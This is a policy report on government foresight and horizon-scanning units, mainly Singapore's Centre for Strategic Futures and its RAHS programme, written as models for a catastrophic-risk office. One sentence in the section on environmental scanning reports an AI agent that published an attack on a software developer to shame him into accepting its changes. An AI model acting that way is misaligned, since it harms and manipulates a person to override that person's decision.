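# Government foresight and horizon-scanning units as models for a catastrophic-risk office

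## What foresight units do and how to judge their influence

Government foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, rather than the prediction of one, to improve the decisions officials make now. Any ministry can do some of it or hire consultants to do it, but several governments also keep a foresight unit, a standing team whose main job is foresight, the search for early signs of change, or both. The best-known examples are in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. Some units sit at the centre of government, among the offices that serve the head of government and coordinate ministries. Foresight units are usually advisory, so they can inform or recommend but cannot require anyone to act or even reply.

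Foresight units have become a possible model for catastrophic-risk offices, which mostly do not exist yet. Such an office's main duty would be to identify catastrophic risks and see that government reduces them. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a national or global scale far beyond ordinary emergencies, including harm that could end or permanently cripple civilisation. Such events are rare or have never happened, so there is little past data from which to calculate their odds, and foresight is meant for questions of that kind. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* proposes a method that starts with a search for faint signs and ends with scenarios in which several risks interact. *Key concepts*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, likewise recommends that officials who assess and plan for risks search systematically for such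 signs. Foresight units already do this work inside government, which makes them the natural precedent. However, they mostly identify risks, and it is much less obvious whether their record offers any help with reducing them.

### Foresight, forecasts and risk assessments

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of threats, opportunities and change. Practitioners read journals, news and patent filings, run text-mining software and survey experts. Guides differ on how far ahead they should look. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, from the Government Office for Science, which advises the British prime minister and cabinet on science, sets the threshold at the end of the current parliament. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) sets it at more than ten years.

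Horizon scanners look for weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of changes that may become important. The Government Office for Science describes them as background noise that may form part of a pattern once somebody connects it with other information. The ambiguity is unavoidable, because by the time everyone agrees on what a sign means, it is no longer a weak signal and much of the time for acting on it has passed.

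Scenario planning means writing several internally consistent accounts of the future and testing plans against them. A common method uses two major uncertainties as axes and combines their extremes into four scenarios. In the British guide's example, one axis runs from a UK that follows in innovation to a UK that leads, and the other from closed nations to open ones. Planners then test an existing policy in each scenario to find where it fails, which the OECD's *Futures & Foresight* calls wind-tunnelling. The scenarios aren't predictions, and officials can learn that a plan is fragile because it works in only one of them without estimating any probabilities.

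Forecasters assign probabilities to events. A forecaster might say that there is a 4% chance of a given virus spreading between people by the end of next year. The glossary in *Foresight*, a publication of Singapore's foresight unit, the Centre for Strategic Futures, uses "forecasting" more narrowly, for quantitative models that extrapolate from the past, though people also make forecasts by judgement. Either way, anyone can later compare the stated odds with what happened. Foresight practitioners mostly don't give odds. According to the OECD, they select signals for their power to challenge what an organisation believes, rather than for how likely the signals are to come true. That is reasonable when the odds are unknowable, but it means a foresight unit cannot build up the kind of track record that a forecaster can.

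A national risk assessment is a government's ranked list of dangers, usually scored by likelihood and impact over a few years. Britain keeps an internal National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an external version, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). A related document, the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), shows the scoring most clearly. For each hazard, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after discarding extreme variations. They then give the scenario one score from 1 to 5 for how likely it is within five years and another for the damage it would do.

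This is sensible for ordinary emergencies, but it misses some catastrophic risks. A danger fifteen years away falls outside the window, and the most extreme versions of a danger drop out before scoring starts. Foresight could in principle cover both. However, a horizon scan often lacks the risk owners that the risk assessment has. A risk owner is the minister, official or department answerable for acting on a named risk. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that each risk on the British list belongs to a department or other government organisation.

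### From warning to action

Suppose vets in a farming province start to see an unfamiliar virus in pigs, and two farm workers fall ill and recover. Seven things must happen for these early signs to make the country safer. Somebody must notice the virus, interpret it, and deliver a warning to a person with power. A risk owner must accept the warning, a finance ministry must fund a response, an agency must act, and somebody must check the result.

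**Notice.** An analyst in the foresight unit comes across the cases in a regional veterinary bulletin. This step is getting easier. The OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in strategic foresight* surveyed 167 foresight practitioners, most of whom were already using AI to scan for signals.

**Interpret.** Two mild cases may be the start of a pandemic or may be nothing. According to the Union of International Associations' encyclopedia of world problems, indicators need analysis to be meaningful, and specialists have worked more on improving them than on theories of what they foretell. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), which draws on 129 scanning exercises, also lists interpretation as a difficulty. Our analyst writes three short scenarios: the virus dies out in pigs, it occasionally infects a farm worker, or it gains the ability to spread between people.

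The unit then has to deliver its warning to someone powerful in a form they can use. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020), which draws on research into cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, points out that senior officials receive many competing warnings, most of them with a request for money, and so look for the vested interest behind each one. Vagueness further weakens a warning. The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* (2021) complains that pandemic warnings before 2020 generally gave no idea of how lethal or transmissible the disease would be or roughly when it would come, and made few recommendations. The Imperial College model of COVID-19 got officials' attention, in Meyer's view, partly because it showed how deaths might develop under each policy then being considered.

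Foresight units also have to deliver their findings in time to influence decisions. Sweden ran a national foresight programme from 2002 to 2004, but its summary report came out too late to influence that year's research bill (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010, *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making*).

**Accept.** A minister can read and understand the memo and still do nothing. The warning goes further only if a risk owner agrees that the problem is theirs and that it ranks above other problems. The agriculture ministry is responsible for pig diseases and the health ministry for human epidemics, so each has a reason to wait for the other. The health minister may also remember 2009, when critics accused the UK of overreacting to a swine flu that turned out mild. Meyer thinks this memory, along with plans built around influenza, may help explain why European officials underestimated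 the coronavirus.

Foresight is generally weak on issues that fall between ministries. Havas and colleagues observe that governments tend to launch foresight on complex issues that cut across departments, so acting on the results is often "outside anyone's decision-making competence". Britain has tried a compromise since the pandemic. In its latest response to the COVID-19 inquiry, the UK government keeps a lead department for each risk but has the Cabinet Office co-lead on risks that would affect the whole system.

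**Fund.** Unlike accepting the warning, test kits, farm surveillance and early vaccine work cost money. That money has to come from programmes voters can already see, even though the disease has so far made only two people mildly ill.

Even a ministry with money may wait for certainty before it acts on a warning. According to a University of Reading account of the 2021 European floods, authorities could order measures such as evacuations only once the danger had crossed a formal threshold, and people often noted earlier signals without acting on them. De Perez, Berse and colleagues (2022), who study early warning systems for extreme weather, also place the largest gaps late in the chain from forecast to response. Weather is close to the easiest case because the hazard is familiar and the forecasts are numerical. Governments are unlikely to respond better to warnings of an unknown virus.

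**Check.** A year later someone, preferably not the people who did the work, needs to find out whether the kits detect the virus and whether the laboratories could process ten thousand samples a day.

Most foresight units identify and interpret emerging issues, hand over a report or briefing, and leave the rest to others. De Vito and Taffoni (2023), in *Strategic Foresight and Policy Evaluation*, find that governments use foresight piecemeal and mainly when they set agendas and draft policies, with little follow-up. Monteiro and Dal Borgo (2023), in *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight*, repeat an OECD judgement that a shortage of useful foresight is less of a problem for governments than their failure to use it. The OECD calls this failure the "impact gap".

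An advisory body can reasonably stop there, because it has no response budget and commands nobody. Someone else then has to take the warning through the four remaining steps. The units in Singapore, London and Brussels should therefore be judged by how many of the steps their work got through and who took it through them.

### Direct and indirect influence

Direct influence is a traceable change in a law, budget, plan or organisation caused at least partly by a unit's work. For example, a health ministry might add a budget line for test kits and cite a unit analyst's memo in the supporting papers. Indirect influence is a change in how officials think, talk or cooperate that cannot be tied to one decision, such as when a vet and an epidemiologist who met at the unit's workshop start phoning each other when something looks odd.

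Havas and colleagues describe a 2004 international evaluation of Hungary's national foresight programme, which ran from 1997 to 2001. The 62 survey respondents rated cultural changes as the programme's most important effects, above all a longer-term outlook and more mixing of disciplines. They thought it had done poorly on its original objectives, such as steering research. Yet the programme's recommendations, and sometimes its exact wording, appeared in official documents on transport, health, the environment and information technology.

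Matching text is about the best evidence of direct influence available, but it doesn't show whether the policy would otherwise have been different. In Hungary, officials used the text partly because it was finished and available when they needed one. Others could copy Malta's organisers, who decided beforehand to count changes to the wording of the National Development Plan as a measure of success.

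Foresight units do have indirect influence, and the relationships they build may matter a good deal in an emergency. But a unit can claim this influence with almost no risk of being contradicted, and it does not itself provide supplies such as test kits. A unit that can point to nothing else has not shown that its warnings lead to action.

### Why influence is hard to prove

The main difficulty in judging a foresight unit's influence is that nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Havas and colleagues quote an official view that some or all of the successes of early British foresight might have come about anyway, perhaps later. This is hard to rule out because the experts who lead foresight exercises often also advise ministries, so an idea that appears in both an exercise and a ministry may have got there through either role. Havas and colleagues reply that a vision is more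 likely to be carried out if many people develop it together than if only a few people hold it. That is plausible, but the four national evaluations available to them do not test it.

Evaluators of advocacy campaigns have the same difficulty, as the Association of Professional Futurists notes, and have spent some twenty years developing methods for it. It helps to ask whether the unit contributed to a change, not whether it was the sole cause. Even then, an evaluation can come too early to capture a programme's influence. The Swedish and Maltese evaluations came a year after the programmes ended, and the British one while its programme was still running. In Hungary, a government science strategy was drawing on the programme's visions in 2007, three years after the evaluators had finished.

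Secrecy also makes influence hard to judge. Outsiders see only the external version of Britain's risk assessment, and the Government Office for Science reserves some of its foresight material for civil servants. A confidential briefing would leave no public trace, whether it changed a minister's mind or was ignored. A thin public record is therefore not proof of failure, nor is it evidence of hidden success.

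Much of the existing evidence comes from the units themselves. Spain's National Foresight and Strategy Office produced a report called *Spain 2050*, and the government's legislative agenda later took similar approaches. The office attributes this to its work with cabinet offices and experts, according to Monteiro and Dal Borgo, whose source is a meeting where foresight units described their work to one another. The office may be right, but it works for the government that set the agenda, so some resemblance was likely anyway. Germany commissioned an evaluation of its national foresight process, Futur, but the evaluation was still unpublished in 2010.

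An independent review of several countries, carried out by the School of International Futures in 2021 for the Government Office for Science, found a "limited evidence base" on the impact of foresight, most of it about single projects or units. Some practitioners respond that the usual measures do not suit foresight. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Strategic Foresight is a Measurable Activity* (2016) argues that foresight is measurable but that common notions of outcomes may not apply to it. This argument has some merit, but a unit cannot be judged a failure if no outcome could count against it.

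The hardest problem in judging influence is that a prevented disaster leaves no evidence that it would have happened. If the government culls infected herds and the virus disappears, no one will know whether it would have spread, and farmers can reasonably argue that the cull was a waste. Waiting does not help with catastrophic risks. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a country that does nothing has about an 82% chance of avoiding it for twenty years, while a country whose catastrophic-risk office halves the risk has about a 90% chance. Evaluators could therefore learn very little about the office from twenty years without the disaster, and would have to look at the intermediate steps: whether a risk owner accepted the warning, whether the government moved money in response, and whether anyone tested what the money bought.

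## Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures

The Centre for Strategic Futures is a foresight unit in the Strategy Group of the Singapore prime minister's office. *Futures Thinking in the Singapore Government* (Johari and Wee, 2024) puts its staff at about ten, roughly the same as in 2019. Though small, the Centre works close to the people who set the government's priorities. Charlene Han, who directs the futures team, also directs strategic planning, so she runs the system for choosing national priorities and aligning the ministries' work with them. Terence Poon heads the Centre itself, and its senior adviser is Peter Ho, a former head of the civil service, according to the Centre's *Who We Are*.

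Most foresight units would like that kind of access. If closeness to power is enough to turn early warnings into action, the effect should be visible in Singapore.

### From defence planning to the prime minister's office

Singapore's defence ministry began experimenting with scenarios in the late 1980s. Military equipment takes so long to buy that the ministry had to look 10 to 15 years ahead, further than most agencies. Ho, then a deputy secretary there, wrote a paper suggesting that officials borrow scenario planning from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. According to *Conversations for the Future* (2011), from Singapore's Public Service Division, the government tried the method more widely in 1991 and approved it for long-term policy two years later. Officials spent time with Shell's planners in London, and Singapore joined the Global Business Network, a scenario consultancy whose other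 members were companies.

In 1995 the government moved the work to the prime minister's office and created the Scenario Planning Office, which launched its first national scenarios in 1997. While preparing them, the planners found that senior decision-makers followed geopolitics and the economy closely but gave less attention to national identity. They therefore wrote "Hotel Singapore", about a rich, cosmopolitan city whose citizens feel no more attached to it than hotel guests, and "A Home Divided", about a country where people identify with their own communities more than with the nation. The same year, the government began to require ministries to review their strategies against the scenarios.

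The office became the Strategic Policy Office in 2003 and took on more of the follow-up. It set up teams from several agencies to work on issues the scenarios had helped to raise, such as the situation of middle-income workers, and began working with the finance ministry to link planning and budgeting. By then a run of crises had convinced officials that they needed more than scenarios. In 2004 the government added a framework for managing risks across all ministries and a risk-scanning programme with its own software. The framework's first results were too tangled to use. Some senior officials called them a "spaghetti bowl", and later rounds concentrated on the largest risks.

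The Centre for Strategic Futures opened within the Strategic Policy Office in early 2009, though some accounts date it to 2010. The government wanted one team to bring together work on scenarios, scanning and risk, with the freedom to study matters that nobody yet considered urgent. The Centre's staff like to describe their place in government as "tolerated but not embraced", a phrase from Shell's scenario team.

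In July 2015 the Centre moved into the new Strategy Group. According to the Centre's *Foresight 2019* (2019), the move connected it to the planning cycle for the whole government. The second volume of its *Conversations for the Future* (2017) says that the Centre also became more sensitive to "the concerns of the day", but that it needs some independence from policymakers' current preoccupations. Both aims are reasonable, but they are in tension, because a unit that works alongside the planners gets their attention more easily but probably finds it harder to spend a year on something no ministry has asked about.

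### Scenario Planning Plus

The Centre calls its method Scenario Planning Plus. Scenario planning remains the core, and the "plus" is a set of tools for weak signals and sudden shocks, which scenarios handle badly. The Centre's *Our Approach* sorts the tools under six purposes. As an example, suppose officials are worried about Singapore's food supply.

Officials begin by defining the focus, which means working out what kind of problem they have. One tool for this is the Cynefin framework, devised by the complexity theorist Dave Snowden, which sorts problems by how well anyone can trace cause and effect. Deciding how much rice to store is complicated, but experts can work out a good answer. Predicting how exporting countries would react to each other's export bans in a bad year is much harder, because each move changes the next. Snowden calls such problems complex, and officials facing one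 have to try things and learn as they go.

The next step is environmental scanning, the Centre's form of horizon scanning. *Honing Our Edge* (Tse, 2026) describes the current practice. Staff collect signals from newsletters, social media, events and colleagues in other agencies, and every Monday they spend an hour discussing what the signals might mean. One recent signal was an AI agent that published an attack on a software developer to shame him into accepting its changes. Staff group related signals into clusters, which can become research projects or alerts for other teams. People still do the searching because, in Tse's view, AI tools underrate very recent or local signals. The Centre is experimenting with AI for the analysis.

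Sense-making combines the signals into an overall picture. For food, the team might list the forces acting on supply, such as climate, fuel prices and export politics, and rank them by their likely effect on Singapore. It then develops possible futures. It can write scenarios that run forwards from today, or use backcasting, which starts from a future officials want or fear and works back to the steps that would lead there. To design strategies, officials can play through a scenario as a war game, with one group acting as the ministry and another as the exporters. Finally, they choose indicators to monitor so that they notice if a feared future starts to happen.

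Scanning is the part of the Centre's work that has changed most since 2009. That year, its first search for "emerging strategic issues" took six months and produced 50. The second began in 2013 and took 18 months because staff consulted agencies more widely. The Centre concluded that this was too slow for fast-moving developments and switched to producing five to seven issues a quarter. Of 40 issues in one cycle, 18 rated high for impact and surprise, and the Centre commissioned deeper research on nine.

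### A round of national scenarios

The Centre produces new national scenarios every three to five years, looking 15 to 20 years ahead. In 2017 it finished a set for 2035.

The team began by interviewing senior decision-makers to learn what they expected and, above all, what they were assuming. The team first showed some of them a preliminary list of driving forces, the trends and factors likely to shape Singapore, to find out which ones they disputed. The team used the interviews to identify its focal concern, the broad question the scenarios had to address.

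More than 80 officers from different agencies then helped research the driving forces. They separated predetermined elements, which change slowly and appear in every scenario, from critical uncertainties, whose outcomes could vary widely. An ageing population is a typical predetermined element, while the future openness of world trade is uncertain.

In earlier rounds, agencies had joined only after the scenarios were written. This time the Centre printed the driving forces on cards and used them in discussions across the government while it was still developing the scenarios. A group could rank the cards and then ask whether the lowest-ranked ones were blind spots.

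The Centre wrote three scenarios, set against rising nationalism abroad, slower growth and more frequent technological disruption. It presented them partly through a video in which Adam, a 29-year-old in 2035, takes a taxi in each one. It also used a game in which players received some money and social connections, and had to pool them to win opportunities that no one could get alone. In one world the opportunities were exclusive and expensive, in another the best ones were outside Singapore, and in the third they appeared and vanished unpredictably.

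The last step was to turn the scenarios into strategy, for which the Centre admits there is "no fixed formula". *Foresight for Governance in Singapore* (2019) reports that the Centre passed some policy reviews directly to agencies, commissioned inter-agency groups on issues such as the future of work, and kept human augmentation and AI ethics for its own research. It also reports that more than 8,000 officers took part in activities related to the scenarios, about 2,000 of whom played the game. These are large numbers for a team of nine, but they measure attendance rather than whether ministries changed their plans.

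### Routes to decisions

The Centre is an advisory body. Its staff write in *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a February 2026 handbook, that they can "cajole but not force" the people they advise.

The Centre reaches senior officials mainly through the Strategic Futures Network, which it founded in October 2009. Each ministry sends a deputy secretary, the rank just below its top official, because the Centre wanted members who could direct staff and resources themselves. In 2011 the network met every two months, chaired by the head of the civil service. The Centre's *Networks* now describes quarterly meetings, plus a separate forum for the staff who do the futures work. The permanent secretaries, who run the ministries, sit on the Centre's advisory board. The Centre therefore has a regular way to get warnings to people with power, which many foresight units lack.

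Training is a slower way for the Centre to have influence. About 170 officers a year take its FutureCraft courses, and it gives about eight workshops a year within the leadership courses that officials take as they rise. Members of the Administrative Service, the elite corps that supplies most permanent secretaries, rotate through foresight work, and in 2019 the Centre described a specialist career track as "emerging". Training may well be very valuable, since an official who learns to use scenarios at 30 may run a ministry 20 years later, but its influence is indirect.

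The link between foresight and spending is harder to establish. Ho wrote in 2011 that the government had embedded scenarios in its annual planning and budget cycles. Ng (2013) repeats this almost word for word in *Whole-of-government integrated risk management in Singapore*, so the second statement adds little. According to the Public Service Division, each ministry gets a block budget, a ceiling within which it makes its own final allocations, and the planning process around these budgets takes the national scenarios and the risk framework into account. By 2019 the Centre also listed strategic reviews of whole sectors and budget review meetings with individual ministries as points where foresight is used. A warning could therefore influence spending at several stages, but none of these processes obliges a ministry to spend money on it, and none of these accounts names a budget that changed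 because of a scenario.

Much of the system goes back to Ho. He proposed scenarios in the defence ministry, later ran that ministry as permanent secretary, and pressed for horizon scanning when the shocks of the early 2000s made him uneasy about scenarios. He was head of the civil service when the Centre opened and when deputy secretaries began to attend its network, and his position must have helped attendance. The network continued after he retired in 2010. In 2024 the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote the foreword to the Centre's anniversary report, so the Centre evidently now has other supporters.

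### Policies that the Centre claims to have influenced

The Centre links a few named policies to its work. The oldest is the National Volunteer and Philanthropy Council, which the government set up some time after the 1997 scenarios to encourage volunteering and community ties. The link is plausible, since the "Hotel Singapore" scenario was about people without such ties, and the planners had found that decision-makers were giving the subject too little attention. But the Centre also writes that the themes of its scenarios closely follow the concerns of their day, so a government that was becoming worried about national identity might have founded the council without the scenarios.

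Two later examples are more specific. The Centre reports that its work on genetic tests sold directly to consumers prompted the health ministry to explore how to strengthen a moratorium on insurers' use of genetic information. It also reports that another issue, "faker news", led the law ministry to ensure that misinformation legislation would allow for advances in video and audio editing. Both would count as direct influence, and the second apparently influenced the design of a law, which most foresight does not. But each is a single line in the Centre's own presentation, and faked video was already a familiar worry by 2019, so the officials working on the law may well have thought of it themselves. A supporting statement from either ministry would make the case much stronger. The Centre also lists issues it had left on the "back-burner", including growing loneliness, but does not say how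 many issues produced no result.

The Centre's claim that its 2010 scenarios were prescient is weaker still. It cites "Brittle Red Dot", a scenario in which xenophobia tore society apart, and notes that relations between Singaporeans and foreigners needed attention in the following years. But by 2011 the Public Service Division already listed tensions over the influx of foreigners among the country's current challenges.

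In 2011 the Public Service Division listed a new horizon-scanning unit at the Agri-Food and Veterinary Authority as one of the results of the Strategic Futures Network. In 2017 the Centre said instead that the authority created the unit after the industrial chemical melamine unexpectedly turned up in milk powder and pet food in China. Both accounts may be right, if the scandal prompted the authority to act on an idea it got from the network.

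Academic work on the Centre mostly concerns its origins. In *The adoption and institutionalization of governmental foresight practices in Singapore*, Choo and Fergnani (2021) interviewed 11 "elite informants" and analysed published material to explain why foresight took hold in the government. The most basic of the five factors they identify is the role of institutional entrepreneurs, people who use their position to establish a new practice. Ho's career fits this description closely. These entrepreneurs justified foresight by appealing to Singapore's sense of vulnerability, an argument that suited technocrats who wanted steady economic progress.

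The study helps to explain why the Centre exists, but it does not evaluate the Centre's work. A practice can become established because influential people believe in it, whether or not it improves decisions. Choo and Fergnani also ask other researchers to check their interpretation against further evidence.

Nearly everything else on record about the Centre comes from the Centre itself or other parts of the government. Outsiders rely on the same material. *The 30-Year History of Singapore's Foresight Planning*, by RSPRC, a research centre at National Taiwan University, cites the Centre and the Public Service Division for its description of the method. Choo and Fergnani find foresight underdeveloped in Singapore's private sector and universities, which leaves few people in the country able to check these accounts.

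The Centre's staff acknowledge that foresight is hard to evaluate. Johari and Wee list this among their challenges because the effects take so long to appear. *Thinking About Tomorrow* suggests judging a project by signs of indirect influence, namely whether people share it, want to find out more, become more willing to discuss awkward topics, or start to spot changes earlier.

### Shocks that the planners missed

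Singapore's Public Service Division acknowledges that the scenarios did not anticipate the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the discovery of a terrorist network in Singapore that led to arrests in 2002, or the SARS epidemic of 2003. It blames a method that extended current trends and took about two years per round, with little chance to update the scenarios during a round. These admissions are easier to believe than the planners' claims of success, because the planners had little reason to invent failures.

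It is fairer to judge foresight work by whether it left Singapore readier for an event than by whether it predicted the event. The Public Service Division writes that the country responded aggressively to the H1N1 influenza outbreak because of its experience with SARS, and that the response would otherwise have been weaker. Officials seem to have learned from an actual epidemic what they had not learned from years of scenarios. In the early months of COVID-19, the Centre wrote fortnightly briefs on near-term issues for colleagues busy with the emergency. The briefs may have been useful as support during the crisis, but they did not warn of it.

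The Public Service Division also questions whether the government would have done anything differently if the scenarios had identified the risk of a severe financial crisis. Protection is expensive, and no single country can fully protect itself against a global crash. Planners also have a reason to tone down a radically different future, because describing one may make them look subversive or out of touch. The Centre's move closer to strategic planning could have strengthened that temptation, though nobody seems to have studied this.

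### What depends on Singapore

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since before independence in 1965, so no incoming government has been able to abolish its predecessor's foresight unit. Ministers are also more interested in scenarios for 2035 if they expect their party to be in power then. A long-serving official such as Ho could push the same idea for decades. Countries where power changes hands cannot rely on these advantages.

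Long rule by one party may also narrow the range of futures the Centre considers. Each round of scenarios begins with the views of senior decision-makers, most of whom have spent their careers under the same party. A scenario in which the party itself was the problem would be awkward to write. To hear other views, the Centre meets more than 200 outside thinkers a year, and its fellows include the science fiction writer Ken Liu.

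Singapore is also small enough that one deputy secretary from each ministry can fit around a table and 80 officers can cover much of what the government does. In a 2011 memo to their successors in 2030, the Centre's staff wrote that they had mostly treated the future as the result of outside forces to which Singapore must adapt, and that they wanted to be more "activist" as well. Because it is small, Singapore has little say over whether a pandemic starts abroad or how other countries build dangerous technology, so its foresight leans towards preparation. A larger country has more power to prevent such things, and its foresight unit would need to look for ways of doing so.

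### Extreme risks

The Centre does not appear to have published a study devoted to existential or catastrophic risk. Its *Foresight 2015* (2015) covers subjects such as automation, national identity, trust in the public service and renewable energy. In August 2026 the Centre's *Media Centre* listed 86 items. The ten newest included pieces on assisted dying and the changing world order, and none had a title about threats to human survival.

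Some of the Centre's work comes close to studying catastrophic risk. Singapore's planners have written climate change scenarios that trace the effects of warming on farming, migration and geopolitics. An early list of emerging issues included cyber-terrorism and conflicts over resources, and the Centre has since held discussions on how to govern AI. This work is mostly about what such changes would mean for Singapore's policies, and much less about the worst that could happen.

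The Public Service Division's history considers the most extreme case, an asteroid large enough to destroy the planet, and concludes that Singapore probably cannot prepare for it in any meaningful way because the cost would be prohibitive. That is sensible for a country of about five million people. The history then recommends managing each risk so that the government does not have to pay for protection up front. This approach suits dangers that build slowly enough for a government to spend more as they approach, but it works badly for a fast-moving catastrophe, because stockpiles and safeguards have to exist beforehand.

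The Centre's way of choosing issues could accommodate extreme risks. At first, senior leaders ranked emerging issues partly by likelihood, which pushes improbable dangers down the list. By 2017 the Centre was asking agencies to rate an issue only on its impact and how much it would surprise them, and a severe engineered pandemic could score high on both. But the Centre also began consulting agencies early to confirm that an issue was relevant and that somebody would take ownership of it. A danger that no agency regards as its own could drop out at that point, before anyone has studied it.

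## Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme

In 2004 Singapore launched the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, or RAHS, which used software to search for early signs of shocks. The government put it under the National Security Coordination Secretariat (NSCS), the unit in the prime minister's office that coordinates security planning. The Centre for Strategic Futures, which writes the national scenarios, mostly studies gradual changes in society and the economy. RAHS grew out of fears about terrorism and epidemics, so its work is closer than the Centre's to what a catastrophic-risk office would do.

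### Terrorism and SARS

In October 2002 Peter Ho, then the top official in Singapore's defence ministry, flew to Virginia to meet John Poindexter, a retired admiral at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *The Social Laboratory* (Harris, 2014) describes how Poindexter sketched a system called Total Information Awareness on a whiteboard. Analysts would imagine terrorist plots and work out what traces the plotters would leave. Software would then search for those traces in emails, phone logs, airline bookings, card payments and medical records. Bombers had killed 202 people in Bali ten days earlier, and Ho wanted to know whether the system could detect warning signs of terrorism in Singapore. In a passage of Harris's article reproduced by the blog Bonjour Planet Earth (2014), Ho recalls being impressed by the "sheer audacity of the concept".

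SARS reached Singapore a few months later. After the outbreak died down, Ho and his colleagues used Poindexter's ideas in a simulation to test whether they could have detected it. Harris reports that Ho called the results very encouraging. SARS seems to have widened Ho's interest from catching terrorists to noticing shocks of any kind.

The design came out of a workshop in 2004. The Public Service Division lists Poindexter, John Petersen and Jeff Jonas among the influences on it. Petersen was a futurist who studied "wild cards", improbable events with very large effects, and Jonas was an IBM scientist whose software linked databases to find unusual behaviour. Officials expected shocks to still surprise them, and hoped only to make the surprises rarer and smaller. The Register (2007) reported in March that the programme's software was a working prototype, due for deployment that autumn.

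A lack of scanning may not have been the main problem. The Risk Society and Policy Research Center in Taiwan, drawing on the Centre for Strategic Futures, reports that when the attacks of 11 September 2001 happened, Singapore's planners were already trying to convince officials that terrorism could become a serious threat. If so, some people in government had noticed the danger but could not get others to accept it, and better software would not have changed that.

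### What the software and the analysts did

A Singapore Management University notice (SMU, 2007) describes RAHS as software to help analysts pick up weak signals of worrying trends, crises and turning points. The fullest public account of its use is Brockmann's (2013) interview with the programme's director, Chew Lock Pin, in *Integrating Foresight into Policy*.

RAHS users started with a question. In 2008, for example, students at the university used the software to study the supply chain for agricultural commodities, according to SMU (2008). It gathered a large amount of material, extracted information from it and displayed the results visually. Programs of this kind usually tag the names, places and events in each text and then group texts with similar tags, so reports about one country's rice harvest would end up together even if they came from a farming newsletter, a shipping bulletin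 and a newspaper. An analyst still had to read the reports and judge whether they were significant.

Analysts could then use RAHS to model how risks interact, drawing the links between them and recording the reasoning behind each link. In the rice example, a drought cuts the harvest, the exporting country bans sales abroad, prices rise, and importers start to hoard, which pushes prices up further. Chew describes the modelling tools as helping people set out their own ideas and reach a shared understanding. The tools did not calculate what would happen, so the quality of a model depended on the judgement of the people who drew it.

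The last step was to share the work. Officials in other agencies could request accounts, and the system stored their discussions so that later users could find them. In *Thinking About the Future* (2010), an essay for the civil service journal Ethos, Ho calls RAHS a shared platform for analysts from different agencies. The Centre for Strategic Futures relied heavily on it for scanning, according to the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank. From 2007, the RAHS team also wrote up findings in publications called SKAN and Vanguard.

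Software therefore searched for, sorted and stored information, while people chose the questions, judged the signals and explained them to decision-makers. Chew hoped that RAHS would become the "Microsoft Office" of foresight, but in 2013 his main difficulty with the technology was still teaching people to use it.

### Three centres and their clients

Until 2012 the programme had a Horizon Scanning Centre, which looked for threats and opportunities, and an Experimentation Centre, which developed the technology. In January 2012 the government split the scanning centre in two. The new Think Centre wrote publications about emerging risks and opportunities, and the Solutions Centre trained officials and helped agencies apply foresight to their own problems. The Experimentation Centre continued. According to Chew, the split was meant to give each centre a clearer role and let it build its own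 skills.

The Solutions Centre taught scanning to groups of 20 to 30 officials and ran workshops in which agencies developed scenarios and tested their strategies against them. By 2013 the programme had worked with the housing authorities on public feeling about housing and with the education ministry on meritocracy in schools. It had also studied cybercrime with Interpol and used "immersive arts" to ask Singaporeans how they wanted to be governed in 2022. Apart from the cybercrime study, this work had little to do with terrorism or epidemics.

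Chew's account helps to explain the drift. He found it hard to get support for foresight because many officials were too busy with current problems. Highly relevant projects backed by a senior manager worked best. The drawback, as he also saw, is that mainstream policymakers will not support many of the counter-intuitive ideas that foresight produces. A unit that depends on willing clients will mostly study what its clients already worry about. A catastrophic-risk office would need the authority to choose at least some of its own subjects.

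The programme also held an international symposium, starting in March 2007. Chew said in 2013 that it took place every 18 months, with more than 300 participants, though observers sometimes call it biennial. HCSS (2008), a Dutch research centre, says the second meeting aimed to discuss methods, present Singapore's programme to foreigners and encourage joint research. McGuinness (2017) records another meeting in July 2017. The meetings probably helped Singapore keep up with methods used elsewhere, but they are not evidence that the methods worked.

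### Integrated Risk Management

RAHS could find a danger without making anybody responsible for reducing it. Whole-of-Government Integrated Risk Management, the risk framework that the government also introduced in 2004, was meant to connect risks to the ministries that could act on them. Ho explains in the essay that this was needed because ministries tend to view risk too narrowly, and one ministry can meet all its own targets while creating a large danger for the rest of the government.

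The defence ministry had built an earlier version for security risks. It knew of no other government with a suitable system, so it designed its own, borrowing parts from the private sector. The version for the whole government has four stages. Officials identify a risk, assess it, communicate it and get it accepted, and then mobilise people and change how they behave.

Officials summarised the results on "risk cards". One card links climate change to disrupted supplies, disease outbreaks, the closure of public institutions and the loss of economic advantages. Larger circles show more extensive risks. This makes it harder for a minister to treat climate change as the environment ministry's problem. Ng also refers to a National Security Risk Register and includes pandemics among the risks.

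According to the Public Service Division, the risks the framework identifies also receive funding because the framework is part of the planning process. If so, Singapore has gone further than most countries in connecting foresight to risk owners and budgets. The finance ministry also set up its own foresight unit to bring this thinking into long-term budgeting, according to the Risk Society and Policy Research Center. But as with the national scenarios, the published accounts do not give any amount spent as a result or identify the ministry responsible for a particular risk.

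### The detection record

The published accounts of RAHS do not describe any danger that the programme spotted before the rest of the government did. The closest thing to a success is the SARS simulation, which took place before the programme existed. It is also weak evidence, because Ho's team already knew what kind of disease to look for and where it had started.

A fair test would also count false alarms. Suppose the world's media report 200 unexplained clusters of illness a year, and one cluster in ten years turns into a pandemic. A system that always catches the dangerous cluster and wrongly flags only 10% of the others would produce about 200 false alarms for every pandemic it detects. Officials would soon learn to ignore it. A simulation of one past outbreak cannot show whether a system has this problem.

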